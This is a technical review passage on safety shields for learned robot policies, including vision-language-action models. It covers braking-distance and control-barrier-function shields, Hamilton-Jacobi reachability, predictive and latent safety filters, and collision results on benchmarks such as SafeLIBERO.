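The proof also has a gap, because one step assumes that the learner's probability density never exceeds 1. This is false for a policy that nearly always chooses the same steering angle. Suppose steering ranges from −1 to 1, the expert chooses evenly over that range, and only a band 0.0002 wide is unsafe. Then ε is 0.0001, and with η at 0.05 the gate accepts every action. The formula bounds V at about 2.2, but a policy that always steers into the unsafe band is unsafe at every step and has a V of 100. Limiting how concentrated the learner's choices may be would repair the proof, but precise controllers are designed to make concentrated choices.

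### Whether a robot can meet the assumptions

All of these theorems assume that the expert's action takes effect in the same step as the request. If a robot makes ten decisions per second and its operator needs 1.5 seconds to take over, 15 steps pass before the operator acts. Cohen and colleagues also assume that an expert behaves the same way whether or not the imitator chose the earlier actions, which may not hold for a person who has just looked up from another task. A robot that braked before asking for help would come closer to meeting these conditions, with the automatic brake as the expert.

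In some states, no expert can satisfy EGPO's assumption. When a robot is moving at full speed a hand's width from a wall, ε is 1 and the bound is useless. The imitation theorem avoids this problem because the robot stays close to what the expert would do from the start. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their guarantee depends on experts never causing the harmful event, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created.

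How easily the local generalisation assumption is satisfied depends on the expert's driving style. If the corridor robot's expert brakes at the last safe decision, continuing for another tenth of a second is harmless 36 cm from the crate but makes a collision certain at 34 cm. From 34 cm, the robot would have only 24 cm left, which is less than its stopping distance. A change of 2 cm therefore moves the risk from 0 to 1, so L must be at least 50 per metre. If the expert brakes a metre earlier, the assumption is much easier to satisfy, because continuing slightly too long is then harmless.

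The robot also has to measure how similar two situations are, and Plaut and colleagues assume that it does so perfectly. In practice, researchers compare numerical encodings of camera images. Agia tested distances in the policy's own encoding and in those of two pretrained image models, CLIP and ResNet18. *SAFE* (2025) uses the average distance to the nearest stored examples as one of its baselines. *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) comes close to the theoretical rule, as its robot asks an expert when the current image is not similar enough to familiar ones. The expert then describes which parts of the new scene correspond to familiar ones, rather than providing an action.

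None of these encodings guarantees that similar images carry similar risks. Römer and colleagues argue that novelty in the policy's own encoding indicates failure better than novelty in the raw image. But a policy trained to drive down an empty corridor may have learned to ignore anything that doesn't affect its steering, which could include the crate. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses separate predictors for unfamiliar input and the risk of failure, whereas the theorems require a single distance for both.

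A robot with fixed weights cannot learn from the expert's answers as these learners do. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for a harder case, in which the learner has no contact with the expert during training and must decide when to yield control in changed surroundings. The corridor robot would have to recognise the crate as a reason to ask for help before any expert had shown it how to handle one.

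## How a shield works when the robot's dynamics are known

A handover gate protects the corridor robot only if a monitor score rises in time, and the learning theorems need an expert whose answers cover similar situations. A shield needs neither the score nor the expert if engineers know how the robot moves. It uses simple physics to calculate, from the robot's speed and its distance to the crate, whether the robot can still stop. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of shields for racing drivers, calls them safety filters and notes that engineers increasingly use them in self-driving cars, aircraft and legged robots.

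### Monitor, fallback and intervention rule

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) divides every shield into three parts. The fallback is a controller built only for safety, such as full braking. The monitor checks whether, from the robot's current state, the fallback could still keep the robot safe after the policy's proposed action. If the monitor rejects the action, the intervention rule determines whether the robot uses the fallback or a similar action that passes the check.

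Because the monitor makes its prediction from a model of the robot, a shielded robot can be proved safe. If the model is right and the robot starts in a state from which the fallback is safe, the robot stays safe under any policy.

The shield keeps the robot safe because every action that passes the check leaves the robot in a state from which the fallback works. If the next proposal fails the check, the robot uses the fallback from that state. This proof does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it covers a large VLA as well as a policy that picks actions at random. The robot may finish its task without ever using the fallback, because the shield only has to keep the fallback available.

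### Safe sets and the least restrictive shield

Write x for the state, u for the action and w for a disturbance such as a slippery patch, and let f(x, u, w) be the state one step later. A safe set Ω contains no failure states, and for every x in Ω there is an action u such that

f(x, u, w) is in Ω for every disturbance w within the stated limits.

Safe sets are easy to find but often useless. For an obstacle that stays still, all the states in which the robot is stationary and clear of the obstacle form a safe set, but a robot confined to that set never moves. Designers therefore want the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which some controller can avoid failure forever. A shield based on this set is the least restrictive possible. It changes an action only if the action could take the robot outside the set.

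Hsu and colleagues show that the best policy found behind such a shield performs as well as the best safe policy found by any other method. Engineers can therefore design the shield without knowing the task. But an imitation policy has not been optimised behind the shield, so the shield's corrections may still make it fail at its task.

### The corridor robot's braking distance

The stopping-distance formula for a human operator also works for a shield, with the control step T in place of the operator's delay. If the corridor robot moves at speed v and brakes at rate a, the shield can approve the command to continue only if the distance d to the crate satisfies

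d ≥ vT + v²/(2a).

At 1 m/s, with brakes of 2 m/s² and a control step of 0.05 seconds, the robot needs 0.05 m for one more step and 0.25 m to brake, or 0.30 m in total. It starts 1.2 m from the crate, and the shield approves the policy's command at every step up to and including the one at 0.30 m. One step later, at 0.25 m, the shield rejects the command and brakes, and the robot stops just as it reaches the crate. A real design would add some clearance.

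The result depends on accurate measurements and on brakes that work as well as assumed. If the measured distance can exceed the true distance by up to e, it has to be at least e + vT + v²/(2a). If the brakes may be weaker than usual, a has to be the lowest deceleration they could deliver. The last column of the table gives the worst impact speed if the designer ignores these problems and keeps the 0.30 m rule.

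| Conditions at 1 m/s | Measured distance needed to continue | Impact speed under the 0.30 m rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sensor, brakes of 2 m/s² | 0.30 m | 0 |
| Sensor reads up to 0.10 m too far | 0.40 m | 0.63 m/s |
| Brakes of 1.5 m/s² | 0.38 m | 0.50 m/s |
| Brakes of 1 m/s² | 0.55 m | 0.71 m/s |
| Sensor error of 0.10 m and brakes of 1 m/s² | 0.65 m | 0.84 m/s |

If the shield checked only the start of each half-second action chunk and could not interrupt the chunk, T would be 0.5 seconds and the robot would need 0.75 m. Checking every action within the chunk brings this back to 0.30 m.

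In the corridor, one line of algebra describes the safe set. Most robots need a more general method, and four are common.

### Shields computed on a finite model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from written safety rules and a simplified model with finitely many states. Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and, when the valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and every valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The method has five steps:

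1. Engineers write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. For example, G(level < 100) means that the level is always below 100 litres. Software turns the rules into an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that also tracks how long the valve has kept its setting.
2. They describe in a second automaton how the water level can change.
3. The software combines both automata into a game in which the environment chooses how the level changes and the controller chooses the valve setting. The tank's game has 602 states.
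4. It removes the states that break a rule, then repeatedly removes any state from which the environment can force the game into a removed one. The remaining states, called the winning region, are the maximal safe set of the simplified model.
5. During use, the shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in the winning region.

For the tank, the shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve stays open for three seconds and can let in six litres, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to 100. The software derives the 93-litre limit, which is not in any rule, by looking ahead.

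Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far.

The model must allow everything the real environment can do. If the real valve let in 2.5 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could overflow the tank. Any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the controller in the game, so the proof doesn't guarantee safety once the model is wrong.

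### Control barrier functions

Robot motors have continuous positions and speeds, which fit poorly into a table of states. A control barrier function describes the safe set by a formula h(x) that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider systems whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f now describes the motion without control and g the effect of the action. The function h qualifies if, in every state, some available action satisfies

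∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often α(h) = γh for some constant γ. The condition allows h to fall quickly deep inside the safe set, but only slowly near the boundary. At h = 0 it cannot fall at all, so the robot cannot leave the set.

At every control step, the shield finds the permitted action closest to the policy's by solving

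minimise ½‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the inequality above.

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) mentions related controllers that ran 200 to 1,000 times per second on a walking robot and scale-model cars.

The difficult part is finding h. The distance d alone does not work for the corridor robot, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards. Ames and colleagues describe a way to build h from a backup manoeuvre: h(x) is the smallest clearance the robot would have if it performed the manoeuvre from state x. With full braking as the manoeuvre,

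h = d − v²/(2a).

The 2016 paper uses a function of the same form to keep a car in its lane, with sideways distance and speed in place of d and v.

If u is the robot's acceleration, the inequality becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

The policy outputs u = 0, which would keep the speed constant. The quadratic program leaves this unchanged until h falls below v/γ. At 1 m/s, braking starts 1.25 m from the crate if γ is 1 per second, and 0.45 m from it if γ is 5 per second. For a controller with a time step of T, Hsu and colleagues require γ to be below 1/T, which is 20 per second here. As γ approaches that limit, braking starts at close to 0.30 m, as in the direct calculation. A small γ gives a gentle stop but slows the robot long before it has to brake.

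A quadratic program can also leave a robot stuck. If an obstacle is directly between the robot and its goal, the nearest safe action may be to stand still, even though a detour exists. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) concerns this kind of unwanted resting point.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Barrier functions often describe a smaller safe set than necessary. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the maximal one by treating control as a contest against the worst possible disturbance. Let g(x) now be the robot's clearance, which is negative in a collision. The calculation starts at the end of a time horizon H, with V_H(x) = g(x), and works backwards:

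V_k(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over w of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) }.

V_k(x) is the smallest clearance from step k onwards, starting in state x, when the controller maximizes that clearance and the disturbance minimizes it. Repeating this calculation for earlier steps until the values stop changing gives V(x), and the maximal safe set consists of the states where V(x) is zero or more. The shield accepts the policy's action if V is zero or more in the worst next state. Otherwise it takes the action that maximizes V in the worst next state.

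For the corridor robot, V is d − v²/(2a), apart from a small effect of the control step. This matches the barrier function because the robot can do no better than brake fully. At a distance of 1.2 m and a speed of 1 m/s, V is 0.95 m.

On most robots the calculation has to store V on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, the corridor robot's distance and speed need 10,000 grid points. Six variables need 10¹², and the 14 joint angles and speeds of a seven-joint arm need 10²⁸. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables, while Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put it at four. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but their estimates alone come with no guarantee.

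### Predictive shields

A predictive shield needs only a fallback controller and a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still, so it doesn't have to compute the whole safe set. At each control step, it simulates the policy's action for one step and then the fallback. If the simulated robot reaches the known safe set without failing, the real robot executes the policy's action. Otherwise, the robot uses the fallback, which passed the same test one step earlier.

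When disturbances are possible, a single simulation can miss failures, so the shield has to compute all the states the robot might reach. The robot must avoid failure and end inside the known safe set in every case. For the corridor robot, this means simulating with the weakest brakes and the largest sensor error, which gives the same distances as in the table.

The fallback determines how restrictive the shield is. If a car's shield can only brake, it has to reject actions that would be safe for a car able to swerve. Tube model predictive control, a more flexible version, plans a new route to safety at every step. It looks for a plan whose first action is close to the policy's, and it leaves room around the plan for disturbances. If the solver finds no plan, the robot follows the rest of the last plan it found.

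Predictive shields also suit places the robot has not mapped. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot avoids collisions with stationary obstacles if its shield allows only actions after which the robot can still stop within floor already confirmed as free. If the corridor robot approaches a blind corner with only 0.2 m of confirmed floor ahead, the braking formula limits it to 0.8 m/s, and the shield needs no information about what is behind the corner.

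### Replacing, projecting or masking an action

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways of correcting an unsafe action. The function φ(x, u) equals 1 if the shield can verify that action u is safe in state x, and 0 otherwise.

**Replacement** executes u if φ(x, u) = 1 and otherwise executes ψ(x), an action that does not depend on the policy's choice. ψ(x) can be the fallback or a random safe action. Replacement can be very fast because it needs only one safe action.

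**Projection** executes the action û closest to u that satisfies φ(x, û) = 1. The quadratic program with a barrier function works this way. Projection changes the policy's action as little as possible, but which action is closest depends on the units. A small change in a joint angle may matter more than a large change in speed.

**Masking** removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If the list of actions is finite, masking divides each safe action's probability by the total probability of the safe actions. Suppose a policy continues with probability 0.90, steers left with 0.06 and brakes with 0.04. If continuing is unsafe, the masked policy steers left with probability 0.6 and brakes with 0.4. Continuous actions are harder to mask. Krasowski and colleagues propose a method, but it requires the safe actions to form a box centred in the box of all actions.

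They compared the three by training controllers with shields to balance an inverted pendulum and to hold a simulated drone in place, using five learning algorithms with ten runs of each. No shielded controller broke a safety rule, but the unshielded ones still did at the end of training. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest reward on average and required fewer interventions than projection.

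Projection has two weaknesses that may also matter for imitation policies. It moves the action to the edge of what is safe, which can leave few safe actions at the next step. Small rounding errors also left some optimisation problems without a solution, so projection needed a backup. The good result for random replacement is less relevant, because random actions help a learner explore and a finished policy doesn't need to. For a robot carrying a full cup, braking smoothly would also be better than a random action.

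Alshiekh and colleagues place shields either before or after the policy. A shield placed after the policy corrects its actions, and works even with a policy that was already trained without the shield. If the policy can rank several proposed actions, the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one.

### What the guarantee requires

A shield's proof applies to a real robot only while its conditions hold. The first is that the model's error limits cover everything the robot may encounter. Krasowski and colleagues suggest testing whether the model covers recorded behaviour, but recordings made on dry floors don't show how the robot behaves on a wet one. According to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), disturbances that the design did not include can push a system out of its safe set, though the system stays within a larger set around it. Ames and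 colleagues add that the controller then drives the system back. This is useful for a car that drifts slightly towards the edge of its lane, but it cannot prevent damage if the robot has already hit a crate.

The shield also needs correct estimates of the state. A laser scanner's beam may pass through a glass door, so that the scanner measures several metres of free space and the braking calculation lets the robot drive into the door. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) points out that existing shields rely on a backup controller with no learned components, which is too cautious when the robot needs learned perception to do its task. Shields built from camera images try to address this problem.

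The robot's motors and brakes must be strong enough to carry out the shield's commands. Suppose a designer replaces the braking-distance formula with h = d − 0.1v, which is meant to keep the robot a tenth of a second from the crate. At the boundary, this shield requires a deceleration of v/0.1, or 10 m/s² at 1 m/s. The brakes deliver only 2 m/s², so the robot crashes even though the formula looks reasonable. A milder form of this problem appeared in the cruise-control simulations of the 2016 paper on quadratic programs. The first barrier function ignored limits on force, and the car exceeded the limits for comfortable acceleration and braking. A second version included the limits.

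The robot must be inside the safe set whenever the shield takes effect, including after an operator has driven without it. It must also still be inside the set after a sudden change in the situation. If someone pushes a crate into the corridor 0.2 m ahead of the moving robot, no shield can prevent the collision.

The robot needs more clearance when people are moving. If a person walks towards it at 1 m/s, they cover 0.55 m while it completes its control step and stops, so it needs 0.85 m instead of 0.30 m. The person can still walk into the robot after it has stopped. Designers therefore often settle for a weaker guarantee, which does not count a collision as the robot's failure if another party made it unavoidable.

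Finally, the safety rules must cover the actual hazard. The water tank's rules prevent overflow but not scalding. A rule against touching anything would stop a robot arm from grasping a cup, so a rule for that task has to allow contact and state how much force is acceptable. Krasowski and colleagues found that most research covers simple rules, such as staying stable or avoiding a forbidden region, and that real requirements like traffic law are more complex.

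In practice, a shield can allow many violations. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, tested shields on policies that were still learning, in four simulated tasks. A shield that switched to a fallback recorded no violations on the two simpler tasks but an average of 50 on a drone. On a four-legged robot, a barrier-function shield recorded about 17,500 violations, compared with 1,900 without a shield. Cao and colleagues attribute the poor results on the harder tasks to abrupt interventions that disrupted learning. But the theorem holds for any policy, even one that learns badly, so at least one of its conditions must also have failed.

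Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, argues that this gap is general. Guarantees are very difficult to transfer from theory to real robots, and engineers typically base safety margins on experience or rules of thumb. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the logic for switching between redundant systems can also fail, and that research on safety algorithms pays too little attention to this problem.

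### Computing time and excess caution

Every way of building a shield gets harder as robots become more complex. The number of states in a finite model grows exponentially with the number of joints, as it does in a grid. An arm with seven joints, each with ten possible positions and ten possible speeds, has 10¹⁴ states. Barrier functions are quick to use, but there is no general method for finding them for complicated robots. A predictive shield has to finish its simulation within one control step, and robust planning is often fast enough for a fast-moving system only if the model is linear.

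One remedy is to design the shield using a simpler model of the robot. *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024) explains how to build barrier functions for complex robots from those for simpler models. A legged robot's shield might treat it as a point moving across the floor and leave balance to another controller. The shield's safety margin then has to cover the difference between the point's path and the robot's.

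Such margins add up and can keep a robot from doing its task. With a sensor error of 10 cm, the corridor robot has to stop when its sensor reads 10 cm, so it can never dock with a shelf. Assuming the worst of other people can stop a robot altogether. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the motorway exit because they could not find a gap safe enough to merge into. Shields that adapt to observed behaviour are less cautious, but they usually guarantee safety for all future time only if people behave as the designer assumed.

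A least restrictive shield intervenes at the last possible moment, and if the policy keeps choosing dangerous actions, control can switch rapidly between the policy and the shield and make the robot jerk. *Safety with Agency* presents a smoother shield for racing drivers that changes their inputs as little as it can. Princeton University reports that drivers had a less jerky ride and were more satisfied with this shield than with a least restrictive one.

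## Shields that rely on cameras and learned models

The braking shield in the corridor needs the distance to the crate. A robot controlled by a VLA has only images, so its shield must first estimate what to avoid, where it is and how large it is. The safety proof then shows only that the robot avoids the object if these estimates are right. If the camera software fails to detect the crate, the shield has no distance to check, and the command to continue at 1 m/s passes unchanged.

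### From an image to a barrier function

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, present AEGIS, a shield that works with an existing VLA without retraining it. AEGIS takes five steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the robot's way, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector looks for that phrase in the image, and AEGIS keeps the box with the highest confidence.
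3. Depth readings from two viewpoints turn the contents of the box into points in space. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from their centre and then keeps the largest cluster.
4. It fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses these points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.
5. Twenty times per second, a quadratic program with a barrier function changes the VLA's command as little as possible while keeping the two ellipsoids apart.

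The barrier function h is the gap between the ellipsoids, and AEGIS lets it shrink by at most 10h per second. The gripper may therefore approach at up to 0.5 m/s when the gap is 5 cm and 0.1 m/s when it is 1 cm.

Suppose a depth error puts the ellipsoid's surface 2 cm behind the object's real surface. When the gripper touches the object, the shield still computes a gap of 2 cm and allows a speed of 0.2 m/s, so the robot can hit the object without violating the inequality.

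Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the model has identified the right object, the point filtering is precise and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. The proof therefore covers step 5 but not steps 1 to 4, which produce estimates with no stated error limits.

To test AEGIS, the researchers built SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of 32 scenes and 1,600 trials that adds obstacles to simulated LIBERO tasks. The VLA π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of trials alone and in 68.9% with AEGIS. Its task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because it no longer knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. When the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it, AEGIS raised collision avoidance from 18.7% to 77.9%.

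Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to steps 1 to 3. If the model picks a harmless object as the obstacle, the shield prevents collisions with that object and lets commands towards the real obstacle through unchanged. Step 3 can also remove parts of the obstacle. A mug's handle is far from the mug's centre, so the software may discard it as noise and leave it outside the ellipsoid. Other collisions involved the rest of the arm, which AEGIS does not protect.

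### Moving obstacles and the rest of the arm

If AEGIS fits its ellipsoid once and the obstacle then moves, the ellipsoid no longer covers the obstacle. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the slow vision-language model by reading the VLA's attention, the weights that set how strongly each part of the image influences the computation. They found that one of π0.5's attention heads reliably concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach. Their shield treats this object as the target and every other tracked object as an obstacle. If no object clearly receives the most attention, the shield treats them all as obstacles. Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, and the shield updates every object's position at each control step.

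When obstacles moved, the shield reduced collisions from an average of 76% of trials to 27%. A comparison shield that started with the obstacle's exact position but never updated it had collisions in 71% of trials. When obstacles were stationary, the comparison shield had fewer collisions, in 21% of trials against 27%.

The shield gets its list of obstacles from the policy it is supposed to limit. If the VLA mistakes an obstacle for its target, its attention will probably move there too, and the shield will stop treating that object as an obstacle. Park and colleagues found that early attention to the correct object distinguished successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.89. The shield's list may therefore be least accurate in the runs that most need protection. Their barrier function is also simplified and does not formally guarantee collision-free motion.

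*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) protects more of the arm, with five ellipsoids covering the gripper, wrist and forearm. A vision-language model identifies the hazard at the start, which takes 1.1 seconds on the test laptop. Optical flow, a fast method that tracks small patches from one image to the next, then moves the hazard's ellipsoid every five control steps.

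The proof for this shield requires a stationary hazard, exact geometry and a quadratic program that always has a solution. The deployed system does not guarantee any of these, so Agarwal and Raghunathan treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result. If the program has no solution, the robot executes the VLA's original action. This seems a poor choice, because the program may have no solution just when the arm is already too close to the hazard. In the same situation, Park and colleagues' shield stops the arm.

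The full-body shield in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) can avoid obstacles without identifying them. Depth sensors divide the workspace into small cubes and mark each as occupied or free. The software then solves Poisson's equation over the free space to get a smooth function h that is zero on obstacle surfaces and positive between them. A quadratic program keeps h above zero at hundreds of points on the arm. The software enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between these points so that no obstacle can slip between them. When the robot grasps an object, the shield adds points around it.

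The proof covers the whole arm and the held object, provided that the map includes every obstacle at full size, the object stays within its assumed volume and the motors follow the commanded speeds. Because the robot has to touch its target, the software clears a box-shaped area around the target from the map. If that area were too large, the software could also erase a glass next to the target.

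All four teams tested their shields on SafeLIBERO with π0.5. They counted collisions differently, so the figures are easier to compare within a row than across rows.

| Shield | Protected parts | Trials with a collision, stationary obstacles | Trials with a collision, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Gripper | 82.9% without, 31.1% with | Not reported |
| Attention-guided | Gripper | 82.3% without, 27.4% with | 76.3% without, 26.9% with |
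| Multi-link | Gripper, wrist, forearm | 83.4% without, 27.0% with | 65.6% without, 27.3% with |
| Full-body | Whole arm and held object | 76.9% without, 8.8% with | Hardware demonstration only |

Wilkinson and colleagues also ran AEGIS under their own rules, and it had collisions in 27.0% of trials. They specified which object was the obstacle, so naming errors cannot explain these collisions. Their own shield had collisions in 23.3% of trials without the extra points that protect the held object, and far fewer with them. But the full-body shield's safe success rate was 52.1%, no better than the 54.4% for AEGIS. In many of the trials where it prevented a collision, the robot did not finish the task.

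There is less evidence from real robots. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's test, a small arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 trials with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues showed their robot completing two pick-and-place tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, but this single demonstration does not give a failure rate. Their map updates 40 times per second, so a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 2.5 cm between updates.

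### How many collisions better perception would prevent

Agarwal and Raghunathan measured the effect of each estimate by replacing it with the simulator's true value. In the test where the hazard moved 30 cm away, the policy disturbed it in 46.0% of trials without a shield and 22.4% with the full system. Giving the shield the hazard's true motion reduced the rate to 20.2%, and adding its exact shape reduced it to 18.4%. Perfect perception would have prevented only about a fifth of the disturbances that remained with the full system.

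Perception mattered more when the hazards were stationary. Giving the shield exact geometry reduced the collision rate from 25.2% to 14.4% when the shield covered the gripper, wrist and forearm, and from 31.3% to 21.9% when it covered only the gripper.

Some of the remaining collisions probably come from the unprotected elbow and upper arm, or from the shield's approximate prediction of how each link moves. Agarwal and Raghunathan counted any disturbance of the hazard above 1 mm as a collision, even if the robot itself had not touched it. Averaged over all six kinds of hazard motion, the robot touched the hazard directly in 13.2% of trials with the shield and 53.9% without it.

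Small position errors did limited harm. The shield kept 92% of its benefit when the ellipsoid was shifted by 25 mm and 73% when it was shifted by 50 mm. Naming errors were rarer but more serious. In 6 of 624 trials, the vision-language model chose a plausible but wrong phrase, and the shield guarded the wrong object. These failures were not visible in the overall collision rate, which was 22.4% whether the model or the researchers supplied the name.

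### Latent safety filters

An ellipsoid or a map of occupied space cannot describe a spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, developed latent safety filters for hazards that people can recognise in an image but cannot easily write as a formula. Building and using one takes five steps:

1. Train a world model on recorded robot motion. It compresses each camera image into a set of numbers z, called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state z′ for a given action.
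2. Label the images in which a failure is visible, and train a classifier ℓ(z) to be positive for safe states and negative for failures.
3. Compute a safety value V that also accounts for failures still to come.
4. Train a fallback policy to choose the action that leads to the highest V.
5. During use, predict the state that would follow the task policy's action. If V is above a small threshold there, execute the action. Otherwise, use the fallback.

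For a world model without randomness, the safety value satisfies

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }.

This is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with a learned model in place of known physics, and without the worst-case disturbance. A negative V means the robot will fail whatever it does next. In one simulated run, a robot reaching for a block pushed the two blocks beside it too hard. V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

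The equation is too hard to solve exactly for a latent state with hundreds of numbers, so reinforcement learning approximates V and the fallback using the world model's predictions. This training requires no more spills by the robot. But the world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong, and Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurance.

They measured the combined error on a simulated car simple enough for an exact solution. They tested 250 starting states from which the exact controller could avoid a collision. The learned fallback avoided a collision from 240 of them, and a learned fallback given the car's true position did so from 246.

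### The bag of sweets

The hardware test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recorded runs, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were careful lifts and 150 were lifts that spilled Skittles. They labelled the spills by hand.

They then trained an imitation policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. The opening was sealed, so nothing fell out and the policy learned a dangerous grasp. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in four runs, and in three of those it lost only one sweet. The filter did not hinder a second policy trained on safe lifts, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

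The filter clearly made spills smaller. Its failure rate is less certain, because four spills in 15 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 50%.

The researchers also replayed an unsafe lift with bags and backgrounds the filter had not seen. The filter prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but not with bags of Classic or Peanut M&Ms, which were stiffer. This was probably because the image encoder recognised another bag of sweets, but the world model predicted that it would move like the Skittles bag. With the Classic M&Ms, the filter began to override the action before the spill but could not prevent it.

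### Situations the world model does not know

A world model can also wrongly predict a safe outcome for a situation it has never seen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car and a world model whose training data never included the car driving into a certain forbidden area. The model predicted that if the car entered this area, it would jump to a safe position elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the car drive in.

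These errors also affect the fallback, which searches for the action with the highest safety value. The search can pick an unfamiliar action because the model overestimates its safety.

The UNISafe filter trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement, u. It treats a state as a failure if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds a threshold ε. The safety value then steers the robot away from both known hazards and unfamiliar situations.

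Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration. The theorem guarantees, with a chosen probability, that at least a chosen share of the predictions in a new run from the same source as the training data will stay below ε. As with handover gates, this limits false alarms but not misses, so the filter can still accept a wrong prediction if the networks agree on it.

They tested the filters in 1,000 simulated trials in which a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three.

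| Filter | Trials ending in failure | Safe success rate | Share of steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but overrode the policy in more than a third of its steps. When the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a real Jenga tower, the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary latent filter.

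### Setting the constraint with an image

The failure labels of the filters above are fixed during training, so a new rule requires retraining. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user specify a hazard with an image, such as a picture of objects lying in a part of the table that should stay empty. The filter treats any state similar enough to this image as a failure.

The world model's encoding is a poor measure of similarity for this purpose. On a simulated car, a filter that used the encoding directly accepted 48% of unsafe states as safe. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained an additional network on pairs of images with known positions, which reduced this share to 8%. An ordinary latent filter trained for one fixed constraint accepted 4% of unsafe states.

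Conformal calibration sets how similar a state must be to the picture to count as a failure. The theorem guarantees that if a new state and picture match in the user's sense, the similarity test recognises the match with probability at least 1 − α. The hardware test used α = 0.1, so the theorem allows the similarity test to miss up to one match in ten. The theorem covers only the similarity test, but the filter applies the same threshold to its learned safety value, assuming that value's errors are small.

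In the hardware test, a robot swept small objects across a table. Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 sweeps that would have brought the objects close to the region shown in the user's picture. With the filter, the objects were closer than allowed less than 2% of the time. The method has so far worked only with pictures of situations that were in the world model's training data.

### Setting the constraint in words

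In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter to follow written rules such as "avoid the wine bottle". It receives the rule, the camera images and the robot's joint positions through π0.5's vision-language encoder. They tested it on 50 simulated scenes per task with simple controllers that ignored the rule.

| Task and filter input | Trials with a collision, no filter | Trials with a collision, with filter |
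|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, camera images | 76% | 46% |
| Moving a block, true object positions | 76% | 46% |
| Wiping a table, camera images | 84% | 72% |
| Wiping a table, true object positions | 84% | 48% |

On the block task, the filter did no better at avoiding collisions when given the exact position of everything, so its errors there must come largely from the learned safety value and fallback rather than from vision. With camera images, the filter also reduced success at moving the block from 100% to 40% and the share of dirt wiped away from 62% to 6%.

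The filter responded to the wording. In a separate test of the block task, the robot touched the object the controller headed for in 26% of trials when that object was named and 74% when it was not. With objects the filter had not seen in training, collisions with the named object rose to 52%.

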